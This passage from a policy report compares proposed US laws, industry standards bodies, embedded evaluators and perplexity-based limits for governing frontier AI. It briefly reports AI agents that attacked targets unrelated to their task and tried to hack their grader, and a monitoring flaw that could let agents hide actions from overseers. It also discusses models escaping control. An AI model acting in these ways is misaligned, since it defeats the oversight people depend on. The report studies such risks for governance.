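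Until the Secretary issues a final order, a company can challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the model was probably safe might therefore have to uphold an order that the Secretary had reasonable grounds to issue.

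The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of the June halt on those grounds, but officials could argue that a letter about foreign military intelligence addressed a different danger. The procedure would have helped Anthropic in June by requiring Commerce to give its reasons in writing and say what would end the order. But the controls lasted 18 days, so they could have begun and ended under a provisional order before Anthropic had a right to ordinary court review.

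### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) offered policymakers a range of options in June. Each developer would test its own models and publish the results. At least one independent evaluator would regularly examine the models and publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions.

A government agency could act on four violations: the developer did not complete the required reports or evaluation; the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Only the last requires anyone to find the model dangerous. The agency could bar a company from releasing further models for not letting anyone properly examine its existing ones. This puts part of the burden of proof on the developer,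 as critics of the early company policies wanted.

Anthropic combined this with possible limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself, and it might be able to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, whether the government could act might depend on how cautious or generous an evaluator's judgement was. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that publishing information was no longer enough and that the government needed more power to block releases than existing bills in Congress would give it.

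The October draft is narrower, judging by Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, is not a ground for blocking.

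Anthropic's draft uses these figures in its test for stopping a release, which also requires the danger to be close. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures to determine which dangers a company must plan for, including distant ones.

An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington and persuade a judge to halt the model. No other federal body could suspend a model. Using a single court would make rulings more consistent and stop either side from looking for a friendlier judge elsewhere.

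Making the government go to court first protects a company better than the FRONTIER Act does, under which the Secretary acts and the company contests the order afterwards. It also slows the response to an emergency, so in June Anthropic had suggested faster lawsuits or temporary remedies. Anthropic lost two products to a Commerce letter that month and has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, though its rivals would get the same protection.

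### Amodei's waiting period

The law Amodei proposed would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build a more capable one. This is a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day wait. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, a danger that testing a finished product can miss.

Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, the newest model can help build its successor for 106 of those days. A 60-day wait leaves 60 days, and a 90-day wait leaves 30. During the wait, the company could test the new model and keep using older models to help with research.

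A legal wait would solve part of the problem that Anthropic saw in pausing alone, because its American rivals would have to wait too. But it would not cap the speed of progress, since a much better model might achieve more in 30 days than its predecessor did in 106. Lawmakers would also have to define a new frontier model tightly enough that a company couldn't divide one large advance into many small updates. And because the rule covers work inside the company, inspectors would need access to its research records to know whether anyone had broken it.

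### The Senate draft and the stricter bills

The Senate negotiators started from a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that they also aimed to let the government block unsafe models and to let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described terms under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

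On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks considered this the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". Anthropic had publicly asked for a government power to block models. If the report is right, it helped delay a bill containing one, though it may have had good reasons to object to that version.

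Other members of Congress have since proposed stricter rules. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review it, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of testers could not delay it indefinitely.

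Two more bills appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards before release or internal use. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, which might allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the danger behind Amodei's waiting period. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

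### One ambiguous model

To compare the proposals, suppose each is law and working. A company that has $20 billion in yearly revenue and spends even more than that on AI plans to release a model in two weeks. The model outscores expert virologists on written tests. In a small laboratory trial, novices who used it did somewhat better than those who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. The model's filters block most requests for weapons advice, and there is no sign anyone is planning an attack.

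Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company would first apply its own framework. If the framework required stronger safeguards for such a result, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce it. Otherwise the release could go ahead. The verifier might object, but it could easily conclude that the model's large benefits outweigh an uncertain risk. The Secretary could still issue a provisional order after judging that the model created a foreseeable and material risk now. Making that order final would be harder, because the same ambiguous evidence would have to support a written finding. So the Secretary could probably stop the model for up to 45 days, and perhaps longer, but would not be required to.

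Anthropic's June framework would make the evaluator's conclusion decisive if Congress adopted the tighter limits on the agency. The agency could act if the evaluator found a significant risk despite the filters, or if the evaluator had been denied enough time to run a proper trial. But an evaluator with full access might report that nobody could tell how dangerous the model was. None of the four violations clearly covers that answer, so the company could sell the model.

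Under the October draft, probably nobody could stop the release. The evaluator would have no near-term danger to report, and Commerce would have little evidence to show a judge. Commerce could argue that publishing dangerous instructions creates a near-term risk by itself, but it would need better evidence than this trial provides.

Amodei's waiting period would bar the company for two or three months from using the model to build its successor, regardless of the biological result. It would not by itself stop the company from releasing the model.

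The Senate draft would suit this case better because the Secretary could ask the company to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The company would then have to explain why its filters were good enough for a model that might be dangerous. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have if the company's explanation was inadequate.

Officials would decide before launch whether a model could be released under the three stricter proposals. In one, the NSA could recommend better filters and generally hold the model back until the company installed them. The MONITOR Act would require the company to get a licence, and the SAFE AI Act would require its model to meet the government's standard. Officials would have the same inconclusive trial results as everyone else, but a lack of proof that the model was dangerous would not be enough to release it. Inconclusive results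 could also lead officials to hold back a safe model for months.

### Who should write the rules?

Critics of the looser designs often complain that developers still decide when to release a model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that the law must "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three bills they compared, with no binding federal safety standards.

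The FRONTIER Act's defenders can reply that a licensed verifier judges whether companies' rules are good enough, as well as whether companies follow them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for mandatory audits, had criticised an earlier draft, which the sponsors reworked over seven weeks of feedback. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Purser called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, but still wanted improvements. By December, Purser was warning in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models were becoming harder to oversee. Even a verifier with good access to a model won't give the government much warning if it can't understand the model.

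The bar in Anthropic's October draft has drawn criticism for being too high. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* questioned whether it would be enough to keep a model from going out of control, and Baker Botts noted that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused damage on that scale. The government might still be able to use the power, because the draft requires only a risk of such harm. The more serious limitation is that the danger must be near. For a biological weapon, the clearest sign of near-term danger might be someone trying to make one, and by then the model might already have helped.

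Anthropic answers in its June framework that a power to block models can do damage if officials use it too broadly. It suggests that lawmakers begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that the October draft represents the June proposals and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Like the framework, the draft uses a court and limits officials' discretion. But it would not let an agency act on a significant risk that is not imminent, as the framework would.

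A company subject to the law is helping to write it, which is also awkward. Anthropic knows more about testing frontier models than most congressional staff, and refusing its advice could produce rules that don't work. But the company could also shape the rules around evidence it controls and dangers it expects to manage. Publishing the June framework let outsiders compare the company's public position with its private draft, and the comparison revealed the higher bar. Lawmakers could ask every company to publish the bill text it offers them.

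People who want looser rules have different objections. President Trump said in September that existing law already gave the government enough tools, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one national standard in place of state laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

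The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have given the industry much of this. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The revision Trahan outlined on 19 November would not bar states from doing so. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills and found that none would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

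The bill may have lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, because of the revision. Trahan said she was still talking to him, but by 4 December he had not formally joined the new version. The original had made little progress since July. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But the House was due to sit for only one week before the elections, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no step after the bill's referral to two committees. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

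## Could auditors or a standards body enforce the commitments?

AI companies can accept outside checks without waiting for Congress. In other industries, insurers, customers and trade bodies make firms follow detailed safety rules that no legislature wrote. During 2026 leading AI developers backed both an industry-funded body that would test models before release and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. By early December the body did not exist. The evaluators had started work, but they could only report what they found and could not hold back a model.

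### How a private rule can bind a company

A private body can't fine a company that never agreed to its rules, so it needs control over something the company wants. That may be membership, if non-members can't do business, or a certificate that customers insist on. Visa and Mastercard, for example, require shops that take their cards to meet a data security standard written by the card industry, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. A bank could likewise refuse to buy any AI model without a certificate from an approved tester. A cloud provider could ask for one before renting out computers for a large training run, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon are major cloud providers that also develop AI, so they would partly be checking their own compliance.

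Insurers can also apply pressure by charging more to cover a developer that skips an audit. If an audit cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer's expected yearly payout would fall by $10 million, and it could pass on part of the saving to the developer. This works for accidents that insurers know how to price, but less well for the disasters that if-then commitments are meant to prevent, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a price. A pandemic could also cost far more than a developer and its insurer could pay, so neither has enough financial reason to prevent it.

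Courts can give a voluntary standard legal weight. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. If most developers had outsiders test their safeguards before release, one that didn't would have to explain why. Following common practice isn't a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though carrying radios was not yet common practice.

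A developer that breaks a public promise may also face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceiving consumers. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But lawsuits usually start after something has gone wrong, so they make a release safer only if the fear of being sued changes what a developer does beforehand.

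### An AI version of FINRA

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. Developers would share frontier models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.

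Hassabis wants the body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help write the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so companies couldn't tune their models to pass. Review would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective. After that, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed.

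This second stage would be the strictest kind of if-then rule, but Hassabis doesn't specify which results would cause a model to fail, or which safeguards would let a dangerous model pass.

His plan also lacks much of what makes brokers obey FINRA.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join | Voluntary at first |
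| Rules | Binding on members | Tests, plus practices that companies are "encouraged" to adopt |
| Individuals | FINRA licenses them | Companies vet their own key staff |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, no US deployment for a model that fails |
| Government overseer | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under a statute | Federal, but Hassabis names no agency |
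| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly the AI industry |

FINRA can back its other penalties with the threat of expulsion, which generally stops a broker from dealing with the public. Hassabis's body would have industry funding and federal oversight, but developers could ignore it during the first stage, which is voluntary. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority concerns securities, so making the AI tests compulsory would probably require an act of Congress, the same obstacle that has stopped the federal bills. The voluntary stage could begin without one.

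Hassabis hopes companies will take part anyway because being tested would mark them as important, "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", as TechCentral quotes him. But prestige is a good reason to submit a model only if it will pass. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, points out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because firms and countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

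Voluntary testing has already shown this weakness. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei instead wants the United States to have a government agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release from the agency's first day.

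Supporters of Hassabis's approach can reply that it is more likely to happen. The chief executives of Microsoft and several other technology companies endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like a licensing regime, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The approach would also relieve the shortage of government testers, since the companies would pay for staff and computing power that Congress has not funded.

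### Would the body be too lenient?

Paying for the body would give the companies influence over it, and FINRA's critics think the brokerages that fund FINRA have gained such influence. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses FINRA of favouring those brokerages over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules.

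Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labelled none in the first year. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which used public records of complaints and disciplinary cases to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases and chose its own criteria, so its count is not neutral. Still, FINRA did not use the power at all that year, even though it has statutory backing and can punish its members.

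An AI body could be more exposed to this pressure than FINRA, which has thousands of member firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the body could lose a large part of its budget and expertise if one withdrew its support. The opposite danger is that the established companies use the body to burden newcomers. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned lawmakers that "regulatory capture" by the large laboratories would stop innovation. Hassabis's plan partly guards against both dangers. It exempts models below the frontier and puts independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, although the balance of votes on the board would matter more than the presence of outsiders.

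### What the companies agreed to instead

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering such a body, and Bessent had reportedly helped develop the plan. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The body had not launched by early December.

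The existing arrangement is the six companies' White House accord of 29 September, which Baker Botts describes as having four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee reads the audit reports and enforces repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

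On 3 December the companies and the White House added dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have held its first board review. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditor may begin with little to audit against. If the audit goes badly, the company's own board decides what to do.

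### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei had made a more ambitious commitment, that Anthropic would take on embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, so they can examine training and internal use, which a test of the finished model would miss. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The companies have since given evaluators quite different terms.

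| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Four organisations at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; a six-week project by Transluce; METR and Goodfire on other projects |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the project |
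| Right to publish | No prior approval; METR can explain what Anthropic removed | A broad summary; no right to reveal what OpenAI removed | Varies; Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions, but Transluce can't report on models used only inside OpenAI |

Even the short pilot at OpenAI was useful. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood, a non-profit AI safety group, had not verified the fixes.

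METR has by far the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access and that only METR has employee-level access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

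METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models showed that a company can still keep much of the evidence from the public. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, a wider right than the one it had described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list what was missing. Readers therefore know how far the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

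OpenAI's November agreements fell further short of the September promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but found their access nothing like an employee's. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may speak to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge.

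None of the four projects includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the most serious gap for if-then commitments. Someone doing that check in August could have recorded which work on Astra continued after OpenAI suspected the model was Critical, and whether OpenAI set its standard for adequate safeguards before or after seeing the results. Outsiders still don't know either of these things. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a second project with Transluce in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

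Developers have a legitimate reason to limit some of what evaluators see, since an evaluator who learns a company's methods could later take them to a rival. There are also few evaluators for the amount they have to examine. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". When METR and Redwood investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they had six days on site. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

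### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to overlook problems. Suppose an audit firm expects to make $15 million in profit from one developer over the next five years, and it discovers a serious failure. If it reports the failure, there is a 40% chance that the developer will replace it, so reporting costs the firm $6 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out and the firm will lose $50 million through penalties and lost clients. Keeping quiet therefore costs $2.5 million on average, so a firm that cared only about money would do that.

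| Arrangement | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the auditor | $6 million | $2.5 million |
| An outside body assigns the auditor, and the developer can't replace it | $0 | $2.5 million |
| The developer chooses, but rechecks by a second team raise the chance of discovery to 25% | $6 million | $12.5 million |
| The same rechecks, but the auditor also makes $10 million a year from other business with the developer | $26 million | $12.5 million |

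In this example, either assigning auditors or rechecking their work makes honesty more profitable for them. A public rating of auditors, based on how well their past findings held up, would work much like rechecks because auditors would lose more by missing a failure. But an auditor's other business with the developer can outweigh the effect of rechecks, which is the case for banning such ties.

The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this work. Anthropic's criteria,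 in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include independence and rule out evaluators that own shares in the company. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has an interest in keeping the partnership. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question about independence, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

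Anthropic is also considering non-profits that use their own money and so don't depend on a developer's fees. The developer could still cut off their access, which may matter as much to an evaluator as income. Having an outside body assign evaluators would protect non-profits too, provided the developer had to admit whoever the body sent. The FRONTIER Act would provide only part of this protection, because the government would license verifiers but developers would choose which ones to hire.

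Strict rules on independence also shrink an already small pool of assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Accreditation could enlarge the pool by showing which newcomers are competent, but someone would have to decide which assessors qualify. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question of who would do this under the White House accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from the answer.

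### What would an auditor check against?

Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no equivalent rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Later that year, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued ISO/IEC 42001, a standard companies can be certified against. Certification can show that a developer has a procedure for testing its models. But both documents cover how an organisation manages risk, and neither sets a level of biological or hacking ability at which release must wait.

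The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the AI Act, mainly for uses the law calls high-risk, such as recruitment. For frontier models, the EU's Code of Practice serves in place of such standards. The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance on outside assessment, but its members differ in what they want from assessors and how they work with them, and assessors design their studies differently. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and produce results that can't be compared.

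Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the broader case for leaving this work to private bodies. They call private standards the best "second-best" option and think it a mistake to reject a workable system because it falls short of an unachievable ideal. They argue that the people who write private standards know the technology, can revise the standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, and can apply them across borders. They concede that such standards are voluntary and that industry can capture the process, but think good design and government support can manage both problems.

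The main precedents for private AI safety standards are the standards behind the internet and mobile phones, which companies had strong reasons to adopt. A device that doesn't follow the USB standard won't connect to other devices, so its maker loses sales immediately. But an AI model without biological safeguards still works well for paying customers, and most of the people it endangers are not the developer's customers. Market pressure is therefore much weaker for the dangers that if-then commitments cover, and a private safety standard is more likely to need backing from a law, a large buyer or a court.

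Karnofsky argued for letting companies try things out before anyone fixes the rules, and in 2024 he guessed this might take two years. Those two years have passed, but his caution still looks right for the tests themselves. Models outgrew most of the biology benchmarks, so a standard that had fixed a passing score in 2024 would now be useless or misleading. Hassabis's quarterly revisions are a sensible response.

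The case for waiting is much weaker for the rules around the tests. An evaluator's right to publish, the ban on outside business, and the duty to disclose what a company has removed don't become obsolete when a new model comes out. A standards body could set these rules now and keep revising the benchmarks. It could also require each developer to state, before a test begins, which result would delay the release. The White House accord has no such requirement, so an auditor hired by 31 December could find a serious danger without any rule requiring the developer to delay the release.

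## Can companies and countries agree on common limits?

The White House accord doesn't name a test result that would make a company wait, but the companies could agree on one. Dario Amodei called for agreements of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), published shortly before the accord. Two developments had convinced him that the whole industry should slow down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

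He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to halt training. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The first of his three steps is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own. In the second, leading companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These steps matter most if companies would rather slow down together but have no reason to do so alone, as in the earlier payoff example.

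Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", The Indian Express reported. Neither his reply nor his pledge to admit embedded evaluators committed OpenAI to a particular limit. Elon Musk signed the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. His signature commits xAI to discussing common rules, but the accord's four layers of control don't limit how capable models may become or how fast. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

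### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI offered a more specific plan in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

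They want limits on how much smarter AI may become than people, because people could lose control even of an AI that perfectly shared its makers' aims. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

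The proposal is an if-then commitment for several companies, but OpenAI has not fully specified the limit or the safeguard. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit or date. The safeguard for the first limit would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He did not specify how to measure this milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He also warned that AI could contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, so companies may not have long to work out these details.

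### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers take the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens that actually followed, average their negative logarithms, and take the exponential of that average:

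perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n].

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the average negative log probability, before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or loss. In this example it is ln 8, or about 2.08.

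OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The table gives figures from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and the typical probability each implies, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
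| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but has not yet seen |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the range in the last row in five or six months at the newer rate, compared with about three years at the older rate. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

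Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it after pretraining, before they turn the model into a product. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. A METR employee, speaking personally, called it much better than compute alone for this reason, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic has since provided evidence that compute thresholds can miss capable models. Training most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three American state laws.

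### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made that disclosure on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit.

He mainly objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act on its own. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, includes his comparison of OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses.

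| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

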